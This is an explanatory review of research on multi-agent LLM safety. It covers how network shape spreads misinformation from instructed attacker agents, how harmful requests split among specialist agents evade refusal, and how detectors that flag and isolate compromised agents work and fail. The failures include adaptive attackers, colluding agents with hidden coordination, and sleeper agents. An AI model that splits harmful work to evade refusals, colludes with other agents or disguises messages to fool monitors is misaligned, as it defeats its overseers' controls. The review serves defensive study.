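- a *chain*, in which each agent talks to the one before it and the one after it (5 lines)
- a *ring*, which is a chain whose two ends also talk to each other (6 lines)
- a *tree*, in which one agent at the top talks to two below it, and those two talk to the agents below them (5 lines)
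- a *star*, in which one agent in the centre talks to all the others, and they talk only to it (5 lines)
- a *complete graph*, in which every agent talks to every other (15 lines)

The chain, tree and star have the same number of links between agents, but an attacker at the end of a chain sends messages directly to one agent, while an attacker at the centre of a star sends them to all five of the others.

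### NetSafe: one dishonest agent in different shapes

*NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared communication networks of different shapes while keeping the agents and tasks the same. The study was led from the University of Science and Technology of China and first appeared in October 2024. It used six agents running on GPT-4o-mini. Each agent first answered a question alone, then in each of nine further turns read its neighbours' latest answers and reasons and answered again.

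The researchers used a system prompt to instruct one agent to defend a wrong answer and explain why the others were mistaken. They put this agent at the end of the chain, the top of the tree or the centre of the star. The agents answered 153 true-or-false factual questions, 127 multiple-choice questions on common sense and 113 mathematical word problems. The main measure was the average accuracy of the unaltered agents.

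The table gives that accuracy, in percent, after the last turn.

| Shape | Facts: no attacker | Facts: one | Facts: two | Maths: no attacker | Maths: one | Maths: two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.68 | 84.18 | 81.37 | 87.61 | 83.72 | 82.74 |
| Ring | 91.83 | 78.17 | 71.73 | 88.79 | 83.89 | 79.65 |
| Tree | 92.59 | 75.03 | 63.40 | 87.61 | 83.01 | 68.14 |
| Star | 92.92 | 66.80 | 57.03 | 89.38 | 84.78 | 73.23 |
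| Complete | 93.46 | 80.39 | 58.50 | 89.38 | 85.84 | 73.45 |

One attacker lowered accuracy on facts in every shape, by 9.5 points in the chain and 26 in the star. Yu and colleagues call it *agent hallucination* when misinformation from one agent misleads the whole group. In one of their transcripts, with two attackers, the agents discuss whether the first law of thermodynamics says that energy cannot be created or destroyed. The attackers argue that this is false because it leaves out that energy can change form. An unaltered agent first rejects the argument, but accepts it by the fourth turn and is still repeating it in the tenth.

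With one attacker, the communication pattern hardly mattered for mathematics, where losses ranged from 3.5 to 4.9 points. An agent can rework a calculation but can only try to remember a fact.

The results don't support, as a general rule, the researchers' conclusion that better-connected groups are less safe. The complete graph has the most connections, yet with one attacker it came second on facts and first on mathematics. The "star" also seems to have been denser than its name suggests. Its published efficiency (a measure of how close the agents are to one another) is 0.833, which fits a central agent whose five neighbours also form a ring. A plain star would score 0.667.

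A better explanation may be how much of what an agent reads comes from the attacker. The attacker reaches every agent directly in both arrangements, but each honest agent also hears from four other honest agents in the complete graph and only two in the hub-and-ring shape. This would also explain why the complete graph did so much worse with two attackers, which supplied two of the five messages each honest agent read. With five attackers, the one remaining honest agent in a complete graph answered only 44.25 percent of the mathematical problems correctly.

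On facts, the star's accuracy rose from 66.80 percent with five unaltered agents to 74.88 percent with seven, then fell to 71.1 percent with nine. Yu and colleagues call this a "security bottleneck" and warn that a larger group may be less safe. The evidence for that warning is weak, because accuracy was still higher with nine unaltered agents than with five.

### Predicting the damage from the graph alone

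Running every possible arrangement is expensive, so Yu and colleagues also tried to predict the damage from the graph. They tested three static measures, meaning measures that need only the graph and the attacker's position:

- *efficiency*, the average of 1/distance over all pairs of agents
- *eigenvector centrality* of the attacker, which is high if its neighbours are themselves well connected
- *attack path vulnerability*, the share of shortest paths between agents that involve the attacker

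They then used Kendall's tau to compare each measure's ranking of the five shapes with the ranking by final accuracy. Five shapes make ten pairs, so tau is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by ten.

Centrality ordered the shapes almost perfectly on facts and common sense, with a tau of −0.90 on both. The researchers dismiss it because tau was negative, but a useful measure should give a negative value here, since a more central attacker should mean lower accuracy. They prefer their own measure, attack path vulnerability, for which they report +0.70 on facts. The published values give −0.70, so the researchers seem to have reversed the sign for that measure alone. Centrality did not order the shapes well on mathematics, where tau was 0.10, but shape made little difference there.

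Moving the attacker also had little effect. On the common-sense questions, shifting it by one place in the chain or tree, or from the centre of the star to the edge, changed final accuracy by about 0.5 to 2 points. The change in the star may have been small because its outer agents are also linked in a ring, so an attacker at the edge still talks directly to three others.

### Aggregation safety

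The attacker had much less success spreading bias. When it defended stereotypes, the unaltered agents kept rejecting them at least 99.8 percent of the time in every network shape. In the complete graph, the unaltered agents also influenced the attacker, whose accuracy rose from 4.7 to 22.8 percent. Yu and colleagues call this resistance *aggregation safety* and attribute it to the safety training of the individual models.

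They found something similar with harmful requests. They used *PsySafe*'s dark traits to corrupt five of six GPT-3.5 agents, and let the five discuss requests such as how to make a bomb. The sixth agent's average toxicity score was 0.097, compared with 0.920 for the attackers. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sixth agent was only asked to take part in a discussion, not to carry out a harmful request. In a published transcript, it mostly praises teamwork and ethics. The toxicity score also measures the wording of a reply, so it might miss an agent that calmly agreed to help.

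Resistance to bias depended on the model. With Llama 3.1 70B, accuracy on the same stereotypes fell from 96.22 percent to 69.27 percent in the chain and 70.30 percent in the complete graph. Aggregation safety therefore seems to be a property of GPT-4o-mini, not of groups of agents in general.

The model also mattered more than the shape for misinformation. Unaltered agents running on Claude 3 Haiku ended with 28.57 percent factual accuracy in the chain and 9.43 percent in the star. The chain also did better than the star with GPT-4o-mini, but GPT-4o-mini was far safer in its worst shape than Haiku was in its best.

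### Faulty members of a working team

NetSafe's agents all answer the same question. Huang, Zhou and colleagues studied agents that do different parts of one job, such as members of a software team, in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, published at a 2025 machine learning conference. The first two authors are listed at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, and others at Tsinghua, Peking and Renmin universities and Carnegie Mellon.

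The researchers sorted six existing systems into three structures and made one agent in each system faulty:

- In a *linear* structure, work passes one way, from A to B to C (MetaGPT and Self-collaboration).
- In a *flat* structure, all agents talk to each other in both directions (CAMEL and SPP).
- In a *hierarchical* structure, a higher-level agent sits above others that talk among themselves (MAD, a debate with a judge, and AgentVerse).

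The researchers introduced faults in two ways. One method rewrote an agent's job description so that the agent would make hard-to-notice mistakes. The other inserted errors directly into the agent's messages, by default in a fifth of the lines of each message. The agent teams ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and worked on code, mathematics, translation and judging the quality of texts.

The hierarchical structure lost 5.5 percent of its performance on average, the flat structure 10.5 percent and the linear structure 23.7 percent. The ranking was the same for both models and both kinds of fault. The exact figures are less certain, since the paper's conclusion reports losses of 12.1 and 9.2 percent for the hierarchical structure under the two kinds of fault, which can't average 5.5.

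The linear structure was the weakest in Huang and colleagues' study, although the chain was the safest shape in *NetSafe*. The two studies measure different things. *NetSafe* averages over all the honest agents, and a chain protects the opinions of most of them by keeping them far from the attacker. Huang and colleagues score the team's final product, which in a linear team has to pass through the faulty programmer, so distance can't protect it.

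The advantage of hierarchy may come from duplicated work. The researchers say the higher-level agent sees several versions of an answer from agents doing the same subtask, so it can discard a bad one. A linear team with two programmers and a judge might do equally well, but they didn't test one. The study also covers only two systems for each structure, and Self-collaboration and SPP ran only the coding task. Faults caused the largest loss in coding, 22.6 percent compared with 4.7 percent in translation, so the linear and flat averages may partly reflect the choice of tasks.

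The researchers proposed two remedies. The *Challenger* is an addition to every agent's job description that lets the agent question what it receives. The *Inspector* is an extra agent that checks and corrects each message before delivery. It was inspired by *PsySafe*'s police agent, which criticised replies after the fact. In Self-collaboration, a faulty job description reduced the share of programming problems solved from 76.2 to 43.3 percent. The Challenger raised this to 70.7 percent, the Inspector to 74.4 and the two together to 75.0, which recovers 96.4 percent of the loss. When there were no faults, using both left performance almost unchanged, at 76.8 percent. Adding checks therefore restored most of the weakest structure's performance without changing its basic shape.

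Faults did not always do damage. In CAMEL, an obvious error sometimes prompted the other agent to ask for a correction, and the rewritten code also fixed an earlier mistake. But a code comment stating that the bug was already fixed could lead all six systems to accept incorrect code.

### The epidemic threshold

If a false claim spreads like an infection, network theory offers a way to predict whether it will take hold. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026), by researchers at universities in Hong Kong and Beijing, applies this kind of theory to agents.

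In the simplest version, an agent that holds the claim passes it to each neighbour at rate b, and gives it up at rate d. Let x_i be the probability that agent i holds the claim, and let A_ij be 1 if agents i and j are connected and 0 otherwise. While few agents hold the claim:

- rate of change of x_i = b × (A_i1 x₁ + … + A_in x_n) − d × x_i

The sum in brackets is the expected number of agent i's neighbours that hold the claim. How fast the claim spreads through the whole group depends on the graph's *largest eigenvalue*, λ. Any connected graph has a set of positive values, one per agent, for which replacing each agent's value with the sum of its neighbours' values multiplies every value by λ. When the agents' probabilities of holding the claim are proportional to these values, the claim grows at rate bλ − d. It therefore dies out when b/d is less than 1/λ.

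If every agent in a complete graph of six has the value 1, the values of each agent's five neighbours sum to 5, so λ is 5 and the threshold is 0.20. In a ring, each agent has two neighbours, so λ is 2 and the threshold is 0.50. In a star, if the centre has the value h and each outer agent has the value s, then λh = 5s and λs = h. This gives λ² = 5, so λ is about 2.24 and the threshold is about 0.45.

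The same calculation for the other shapes gives a prediction to compare with NetSafe's results on facts.

| Shape (six agents) | Largest eigenvalue | Threshold for b/d | NetSafe accuracy on facts, one attacker (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 5.00 | 0.20 | 80.39 |
| Hub and ring (NetSafe's "star") | 3.45 | 0.29 | 66.80 |
| Star | 2.24 | 0.45 | – |
| Ring | 2.00 | 0.50 | 78.17 |
| Tree | 1.90 | 0.53 | 75.03 |
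| Chain | 1.80 | 0.55 | 84.18 |

If b/d is 0.3, an agent passes the claim to each neighbour 0.3 times on average before giving it up. The claim should then die out in the plain star, ring, tree and chain, and take hold in the complete graph and the hub-and-ring shape. The chain was the safest, as predicted, but the complete graph, which should have been the worst, was second worst.

### Where agents differ from an infection

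The complete graph probably does better than the model predicts because the model leaves out the effect of healthy neighbours on recovery. Honest agents argue back, so an agent with more of them around it is more likely to give up a false claim. The recovery rate d should therefore depend on the neighbours too.

The model also assumes that every agent eventually recovers. An attacker instructed to keep repeating a falsehood never recovers, so the claim can't die out while that agent remains. Below the threshold, the claim would linger near the attacker instead of disappearing, so the threshold applies better to an honest agent's mistake than to an attack.

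Adding connections raises the risk only if each connection keeps the same influence as more are added. Niu and colleagues show that if a sender instead divides a fixed total influence among its recipients, the threshold no longer depends on the number of connections. A ring and a complete graph then have the same risk of an outbreak starting. It is an open question which version describes agents better. An agent can send one message to five readers as easily as to one, but a reader with many messages may give less attention to each.

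The threshold is also less sharp in small groups, where chance matters more. In simulations with 32 agents, Niu and colleagues counted an outbreak when at least seven agents came to assert the claim. Outbreaks occurred in 4.6 percent of runs when the theoretical growth factor was 0.64, well below the critical value of 1, and in only 19.6 percent when it was 1.20.

They also tested six agents running on Grok 4.3, which answered 36 invented questions. One false claim convinced an average of 0.667 neighbours in a ring, where each agent has two neighbours, 1.333 in a circle where each has four, and 1.667 in a complete graph, where each has five. In each case, that is a third of the neighbours that heard the claim. But the researchers had shown every agent a reliability score for its own information and for the incoming message, and the model followed the higher score in all 420 decisions. Two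 of the six agents had a lower score than the message, so a third was the only possible result. The experiment confirms that more connections mean more exposure, but it does not show how easily agents persuade one another.

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026), a preprint from Polytechnique Montréal, replaces the constant infection rate with one that varies. An agent is more likely to adopt a claim if the source sounds confident and less likely if the two agents disagree strongly. The tests used six agents running on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. Under attack and without a defence, the reproduction number (the average number of further false claims that one produces) was 0.86 in a ring, 1.13 in a complete graph and 1.21 in a network with a few highly connected hubs.

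The share of false claims in the ring grew by a factor of 1.18 over five rounds, even though a number below 1 should mean that errors fade. One possible reason is that agents keep producing new errors of their own, which a model of one spreading infection leaves out. The ranking of the three networks may be informative, but 1 is not a reliable dividing line between safe and unsafe groups.

Removing connections can also make a group less accurate, because agents correct one another through them. Niu and colleagues work out an example with 32 agents that are each right 65 percent of the time. To reach 90 percent accuracy by majority vote, each agent needs to hear from 16 others. With the influence they assume for each connection, a group with that many connections resists false claims only if an agent that hears one adopts it less than 52 percent of the time. Above that rate, no network can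 both reach 90 percent accuracy and resist false claims. The calculation assumes that agents err independently, but agents sharing a model often make the same mistakes, so the real benefit of more connections is probably smaller.

### Harmful requests from the user

In all these experiments, the danger came from inside the group. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), from Carnegie Mellon, the research programme MATS and Oxford, instead kept every agent honest and let the user make harmful requests. They compared three communication patterns: a star, in which a coordinator divides the work among four specialists; a chain, in which four agents work in a fixed order; and a *mesh*, which corresponds to a complete graph, in which four agents can hand work to one another freely.

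The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks that each arrangement completed. There were 100 tasks in a web browser, 160 coding tasks and 44 tasks on a desktop computer.

| Model and task | Single agent | Star | Chain | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, browser | 10.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-VL, browser | 9.0 | 37.0 | 21.0 | 20.0 |
| Llama 70B, browser | 27.0 | 35.0 | 26.0 | 36.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, browser | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
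| GPT-5.4, browser | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o, code | 9.4 | 17.5 | 42.5 | 20.6 |
| GPT-5.4, code | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o, desktop | 4.5 | 9.1 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5.4, desktop | 11.4 | 6.8 | 11.4 | 6.8 |

The riskiest communication pattern varies with the model and the type of task. In browser tasks, the star was riskiest for Qwen3-VL by a wide margin, while the mesh was riskiest for Llama 70B by only one task in 100. For GPT-4o, the star was the riskiest pattern in browser tasks but the least risky of the three in code and desktop tasks.

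GPT-5.4 completed at most 3 percent of the harmful browser tasks, whatever the communication pattern. It was less robust on the desktop, where it completed 6.8 to 11.4 percent of the 44 tasks, a difference of only two tasks. A single agent was no more robust there than the groups.

Hagag and colleagues attribute the results to how much of the request each agent can see. A specialist in the star receives one small instruction, such as to click a button, and nothing in it looks harmful. Agents in a mesh see the whole goal and can refuse it. In the coding chain, design comes first, so the harmful request looks like an ordinary specification by the time it reaches later agents. This problem differs from contagion because harm can get through without one agent influencing another.

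The division of labour mattered as much as the shape. In a star, GPT-4o completed 3 to 5 percent of the harmful browser tasks with a single worker and 27 to 38 percent with two to four specialists, so the star shape alone is a poor guide to how risky a team is.

### What can be said about shape in general

No communication pattern is safest for every purpose. The clearest evidence of risk is for a compromised agent at a hub, where it sends messages to all the other agents and they receive few from anyone else. This arrangement had the worst factual results in *NetSafe* with both GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. When agents work in stages, the weak point is any stage that nobody else repeats or checks. To guard against harmful requests, at least one agent able to refuse should see the whole request.

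Limiting what agents share slows a false claim, but it can also hide the purpose of a harmful request and remove messages from honest agents that might correct a mistake. Testing a defence on several communication patterns is therefore more useful than recommending one pattern. Tests of *AgentSafe* used chains, rings, trees and complete graphs of four to ten agents. *G-Safeguard* changes the connections between agents once it flags one as suspicious.

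## Detecting compromised agents and cutting their connections

Developers usually decide which agents can message each other before the agents start work, but an attack may become visible only during the conversation. Some defences therefore use software that reads the messages after each round, estimates which agents an attacker has compromised, and cuts their connections. Much of the later work follows the approach of *G-Safeguard*, published in February 2025 by researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China and three other Chinese universities.

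### From messages to a score for each agent

At the end of every round, *G-Safeguard* takes four steps:

1. It draws a graph with a point for each agent and a link for each channel that carries messages.
2. It turns each agent's replies so far into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It does the same for the messages on each link.
3. A graph neural network uses these lists to estimate the probability that each agent is compromised.
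4. The software removes the outgoing links of the agents it flags. They can still read messages in the next round, but nobody reads theirs.

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets. A graph neural network applies the same function at every point of a graph. If h_i is agent i's list and e_ij is the list for the messages between agents i and j, one layer of the network computes:

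- new h_i = COMB(h_i, AGGR of ψ(h_j, e_ij) over all agents j that send messages to i)

Here ψ combines a neighbour's list with the messages on the link, AGGR merges the results for all neighbours into one list, and COMB merges that with the agent's own list. After one layer, an agent's list reflects its direct neighbours, and after two it also reflects their neighbours. The network can therefore use patterns that no single message reveals, such as several agents changing their answers after hearing from the same neighbour. A final function turns each agent's list into a probability p.

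The researchers trained the network on runs of GPT-4o-mini teams with known attackers. Training reduces a loss, which is −log p for an attacker and −log(1 − p) for an honest agent, where p is the probability the network gives that the agent is an attacker. For an attacker, the loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.30 when p is 0.1.

The attacks took three forms. Some agents had instructions to argue for wrong answers to questions on common sense, general knowledge or school mathematics. Others received harmful instructions through a tool, and others had false messages in their memory.

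### What cutting the links achieved

The attack success rate in these tests is the share of agents that give a wrong or malicious reply. This includes ordinary mistakes, so even a perfect defence would only return the rate to roughly its level before the agents started exchanging messages. The table gives the rate, in percent, for star-shaped teams.

| Model | Common sense: start | Round 3, no defence | Round 3, defended | Tool attack: start | Round 3, no defence | Round 3, defended |
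|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 29.06 | 48.75 | 29.06 | 2.67 | 40.18 | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o | 28.57 | 40.95 | 29.06 | 0.83 | 6.67 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31.93 | 55.64 | 34.01 | 49.14 | 70.69 | 49.14 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 25.97 | 56.87 | 30.25 | 6.67 | 16.67 | 25.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.68 | 74.37 | 29.06 | 17.86 | 67.86 | 25.00 |

On the common-sense questions, the defence kept every model within about five percentage points of its starting rate. Averaged over five models and four shapes, it lowered the success rate by 21.4 points on these questions, 22.0 on general-knowledge questions, 12.7 for tool attacks and 16.3 for memory attacks.

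The exception is Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose defended teams did worse than its undefended ones under tool attacks in all four shapes, by 3.5 to 8.3 points. Most Haiku agents resisted the tool attack without the defense, so the detector may have cut off honest agents whose messages would have helped the others resist. The researchers did not test this explanation, but the result shows that a detector trained on one model's conversations can do harm when applied to another's.

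The network applies the same weights to every agent, so it can run on a group of any size. The researchers trained it on teams of eight and used it unchanged on groups of 20 to 80 agents. After three rounds, 22.8 to 50.8 percent of agents in undefended groups gave bad replies, compared with 0 to 11.5 percent in defended groups.

The main experiments all include attackers, so they don't measure how much the defence harms a team without any. The closest evidence comes from the mathematics tests, where attackers misled some models very little. Star-shaped GPT-4o teams ended with 7.20 percent wrong answers with or without the defence, and DeepSeek-V3 teams with 8.74 percent with it and 7.15 percent without. The harm was small, but these agents all answered the same question and could work it out alone. In a chain where each agent continues the previous one's work, a single cut leaves all later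 agents with nothing to continue. Cutting off the hub of a star stops the other agents from working together, and the hub is also where an attacker does the most damage.

### AgentSafe: clearance levels for messages and memory

*AgentSafe* appeared a month later from a team led at the same university, with co-authors in Guangzhou, in Singapore and at the company Squirrel Ai Learning. It limits what any agent can send, read or store, instead of looking for bad agents. Each agent and piece of information has a security level, and an agent may see only information at or below its own level.

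A component called ThreatSieve lets an agent send messages only to agents at its own level or lower, and verifies any identity claimed in a message. A second component, HierarCache, divides each agent's memory into one compartment per level plus a "junk" compartment. It stores a message in a normal compartment only if the sender has the necessary clearance and the text is similar enough to every criterion in a library of checks. Periodically, a language model reviews the memory and moves false entries to junk.

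The researchers tested the defence on invented personal and company data, with six honest agents and one attacker. After 50 turns on the personal data, it blocked 82.5 percent of attacks that confused agents' permissions and 88.5 percent of those that interfered with stored information, up from 55.0 and 14.4 percent without it. It blocked fewer attacks that exploited relationships between agents (55.2 percent) or changed identities (45.8 percent). The paper's summary reports defence rates "above 80%", but at that point the rate was above 80 percent for two of the four attacks.

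The tests of network shape use a different score, the cosine similarity between an agent's output and the real private data, with identical texts scoring 100. A higher score means the attacker came closer to the data, so lower is safer. For attacks on memory, the researchers compared what an agent had stored with the original, so higher is safer. The averages in the table come from the published scores for groups of four to ten agents.

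| Shape | 4 agents: without | 4 agents: with | 9 agents: without | 9 agents: with | Average, 4–10: without | Average, 4–10: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 54.46 | 44.34 | 64.22 | 39.89 | 61.6 | 41.6 |
| Ring | 50.18 | 47.82 | 77.67 | 45.82 | 57.8 | 43.4 |
| Tree | 59.51 | 43.63 | 74.79 | 43.13 | 63.8 | 43.9 |
| Complete | 57.72 | 44.31 | 61.83 | 44.86 | 57.1 | 41.9 |

In a ring of nine agents, the defence lowered the score from 77.67 to 45.82, a large improvement. In a ring of four, it made almost no difference. On average, the defence helped rings less than the other three network shapes.

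With the defence, the average score for every shape was between 42 and 44. It is hard to say how much private data these scores represent, because two texts about the same person can be similar without sharing any of it. Comparing these scores with the score of an answer known to contain nothing private would settle this.

The clearance rules also have a drawback that these tests don't measure. If agents can write only to their own level or below, junior agents can't report to senior ones, and most teams with a manager need those reports.

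### Agents that an attacker has already persuaded

Cutting off an attacker does nothing about the agents it has already convinced. *INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, calls these agents *infected*. They were never under the attacker's control, but they switched from a good answer to a bad one. Jing Shao is a corresponding author of both this paper and *PsySafe*.

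In one test, attackers were active for one round before a defence dealt with them. By round three, attack success was 11 percent higher for memory attacks and 30 percent higher for tool attacks when the defence dealt only with the attackers than when it also treated infected agents.

Their detector gives each agent two probabilities, one of being an attacker and one of being infected. It looks at the latest reply, how that reply differs from the one before, and the average over all rounds. During training it also pays a penalty for marking an agent as infected when no neighbour looks suspicious:

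- penalty = P × (1 − a)² × (1 − b)²

P is the agent's probability of infection, and a and b are the highest probabilities of attack and infection among its neighbours. If P is 0.8 and both a and b are 0.1, the penalty is 0.52. If a neighbour is almost certainly an attacker (a = 0.9), the penalty falls to 0.006. The rule assumes that agents catch errors only from neighbours. Zhou and colleagues' proof also assumes that an agent whose neighbours are all honest cannot become infected, but an agent can change a correct answer to a wrong one by itself.

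Once it has found the attackers, the software replaces each with a copy of the agent it considers least likely to be an attacker. It leaves the links between agents in place and uses a language model to remove harmful content from infected agents' replies.

Zhou and colleagues compared this method with earlier defences in randomly connected groups. The table shows the percentage of agents that gave wrong or malicious replies after three rounds. The Inspector is the message-checking agent from the study of faulty team members.

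| Defence | GPT-4o-mini: common sense | GPT-4o-mini: tools | GPT-4o-mini: memory | Qwen3-235B: common sense | Qwen3-235B: tools | Qwen3-235B: memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 67.5 | 38.3 | 79.3 | 14.3 | 44.0 |
| G-Safeguard | 31.7 | 13.1 | 18.0 | 26.3 | 7.3 | 13.3 |
| AgentSafe | 55.6 | 12.0 | 24.3 | 75.8 | 0.3 | 47.7 |
| Inspector | 26.9 | 24.3 | 25.5 | 76.3 | 4.7 | 34.0 |
| INFA-Guard | 23.3 | 2.1 | 6.1 | 13.4 | 3.7 | 8.7 |

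*AgentSafe* worked well against tool attacks but barely helped against misinformation, as its design would suggest, because a false answer to a common-sense question isn't secret and the agent giving it is allowed to speak. The Inspector more than halved the damage with GPT-4o-mini but did almost nothing with Qwen3 on the same questions, so its success in repairing software teams does not reliably carry over to these questions.

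### Following the harm back to its source

*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes from Beihang University, Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and City University of Hong Kong. The team tries to trace the path the harm took using a graph. The graph has a separate node for each agent in each round, so it shows when an agent changed as well as which agents it received messages from.

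A quick scorer uses only the replies to pick the most suspicious points. Starting from each one, a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, traces a suspected path. At each step it receives the nearby messages, memory and tool results, and either adds a connected point to the path or stops. Its training rewarded paths that matched the true course of a simulated attack. GPT-4o-mini then classifies which points on the path are harmful and whether the harm came from a message, a tool, a memory or the agent itself. A harmful point is a source if no other harmful point feeds into it. The software repairs the sources, for example by cleaning the memory or running the tool again, and replays everything that depended on them.

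Replaying works better than cutting links. When Yan and colleagues replaced the repair step with simple pruning, the share of tasks the group got right fell from 83.3 to 76.7 percent on common-sense questions, from 96.7 to 86.7 under tool attacks and from 93.3 to 85.0 under memory attacks. The published rates are all multiples of one-sixtieth, so each test probably had 60 tasks, which makes the differences four, six and five tasks. All three favor replaying, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Like the police agent's criticism, replaying cannot undo actions that an agent has already carried out.

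Yan and colleagues also reran the earlier defences, which partly checks INFA-Guard's results. INFA-Guard's advantage over *G-Safeguard* held up for memory attacks in all four shapes but disappeared on the common-sense questions. On those questions in random groups, 28.7 percent of agents gave bad replies with INFA-Guard, 27.3 percent with *G-Safeguard* and 18.3 percent with PropGuard. PropGuard had the best figure in almost every comparison. But INFA-Guard had also led nearly every comparison in the paper that introduced it, so PropGuard's lead should be treated with caution until an unconnected group tests it.

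### Trust scores and corrections to single messages

Other defences keep a running score of how much to trust each agent. Yang and colleagues list several, including DynaTrust, A-Trust and Ev-Trust, which adjust an agent's influence according to its past interactions or signals in its messages. DynaTrust is meant to defend against "sleeper" agents, which behave well at first and turn harmful later.

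A simple hypothetical rule, not the one these systems use, shows why sleepers are difficult. Suppose every agent starts with a trust score of 1, loses a fifth of its score with each harmful message, and is ignored once its score drops below 0.5. A sleeper's score falls to 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and 0.41, so it gets four harmful messages through before the group ignores it. A steeper penalty would catch it sooner but would also exclude an honest agent after one or two mistakes.

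Some defenses also act on single sentences or messages instead of removing an agent. Yang and colleagues mention a 2026 method that repairs individual sentences and is aimed at attackers who cooperate. Another system, SAIGuard, predicts how a message would change the agent that receives it and can block the message before delivery. Both keep the agent in the group, so a false alarm affects only a sentence or a message. *BlindGuard* (2025) instead cuts a flagged agent's links in both directions, so a wrongly flagged agent would lose contact with the group entirely. It learns without labelled examples of attacks, which should help against unfamiliar ones.

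### How the defences can fail

The main experiments on *G-Safeguard*, *AgentSafe*, INFA-Guard and PropGuard all use attacks that were not designed to evade the defence being tested. An attacker who knows the detector could look for harmful messages that it scores as normal. Altered attack text got past *PsySafe*'s GPT-4 filter in a similar way. Graph detectors use more information than a filter that reads one request, so an attacker would have to disguise a whole conversation, but no one has measured how much harder that is. In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, a survey led from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) observe that many systems look safer in one-shot tests than in realistic sessions.

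Cooperating attackers can mislead any detector that treats disagreement with the group as suspicious. If three agents repeat one another's false claim, an honest agent that objects can look like the suspicious one. Yang and colleagues point out that harmless-looking messages can also carry hidden coordination, so a detector cannot prove from their content that agents reached a view independently. They cite a classical result from computer networks that agreement is guaranteed despite malicious members only if these make up less than a third of the group, so seven agents can tolerate two malicious ones but not three. If an attacker fooled INFA-Guard's detector well enough to look like the safest agent in the group, the software would use that attacker as the template for replacements.

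False alarms matter more as groups grow, because most agents are honest. *G-Safeguard* detected over 80 percent of attackers in role-playing teams. If it were also to classify 80 percent of honest agents correctly, then in a team of eight with one attacker, it would wrongly silence an average of 1.4 of the seven honest agents.

Removing suspected agents may harm a group, but the evidence is only suggestive. Yan and colleagues tested AgentXposed, which builds a psychological profile of each agent, questions suspicious ones and removes those it judges malicious. On mathematical problems, it made groups worse in all four network shapes. In the star, for instance, the share of bad replies rose from 26.0 to 41.3 percent. But the Inspector did about as badly on these problems without removing anyone, so wrongful removals can't be the whole explanation. Extra checking may itself disrupt a calculation.

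A detector that works on past messages can act only after some of them have arrived. *G-Safeguard* acknowledges that by the time it identifies an attacker, other agents may already be compromised. If those agents have saved a false claim from the attacker, the claim can return after the attacker has gone, as it did in the chatroom study. For this reason, Jing and colleagues consider rollback much harder in groups than in single agents. PropGuard cleans the memory at the source and replays what followed, but only within the conversation it has access to.

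The effect of removing an agent also depends on whether it can come back. Of the 44 evaluation studies that Yang and colleagues examined, 42 kept group membership fixed, and the other two allowed only limited additions under a single administrator. On an open platform, where removal means banning an account, the owner of a banned agent could register a new account with no history for a detector to examine.

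## Coordinated misinformation and shop fraud on a simulated platform

A malicious agent on a social platform first has to get its posts into other users' feeds. In *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (July 2025), Ren and colleagues simulated a group of malicious accounts attempting this among a thousand agents, once on an imitation of Twitter and once in an online shop.

The researchers instructed 100 of the agents to be harmful, then measured how well they coordinated and how much attention or money they got from the other 900. The study therefore doesn't test whether agents turn harmful without such instructions.

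### The OASIS simulator

The simulator includes a recommendation system, the agents' models, a server that updates the platform, and a *time engine* that determines which agents are active. In *OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), each step stands for three minutes, and each agent has a separate probability of being active for each hour of the day.

The Twitter version fills each agent's feed with posts from accounts the agent follows, ranked by number of likes, and posts from other accounts. It picks the posts from other accounts by comparing them with the agent's profile and recent activity, and favors new posts and authors with many followers. Attracting followers therefore helps malicious accounts reach more agents.

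The Reddit version ranks posts by a "hot score":

- hot score = log₁₀(max(|u − d|, 1)) + sign(u − d) × (t − t₀)/45,000

u and d are the numbers of upvotes and downvotes, t is the time of posting in seconds, and t₀ is a fixed date in 2005. The sign is 1 if upvotes lead, −1 if downvotes lead and 0 if they are equal. For a post written in late 2024, the second term is about 13,000 with one upvote, zero with no votes and about −13,000 with one downvote. Going from 10 to 100 upvotes adds only 1 to the score. A single like from an accomplice therefore lifts a new post above every post without votes, while later likes add very little. The shop may have used this formula, since the simulator's project page, camel-ai's *OASIS*, lists a shop on the Reddit version. Ren and colleagues don't say whether it did.

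To check the simulator, Yang and colleagues replayed 198 real Twitter stories, using the profiles, follows and posting habits of the people involved. The simulated spread differed from the real one by about 30 percent. Stories reached about as many users as in reality, but through shorter chains of reposts. In the Reddit simulation, agents followed the crowd more than people do. When a comment started with one dislike, agents tended to add more dislikes, while people tended to offset it with likes.

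Ren and colleagues changed much of what this check covered. They used a random network instead of real follows, one activity rate for everyone instead of real posting habits, and mainly a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Yang and colleagues had found that real activity data were essential for reproducing real spread, so their 30 percent error doesn't apply to the collusion study. For this reason, Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025) argue in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* that researchers should measure a simulation's realism in the setting for which they fitted its parts.

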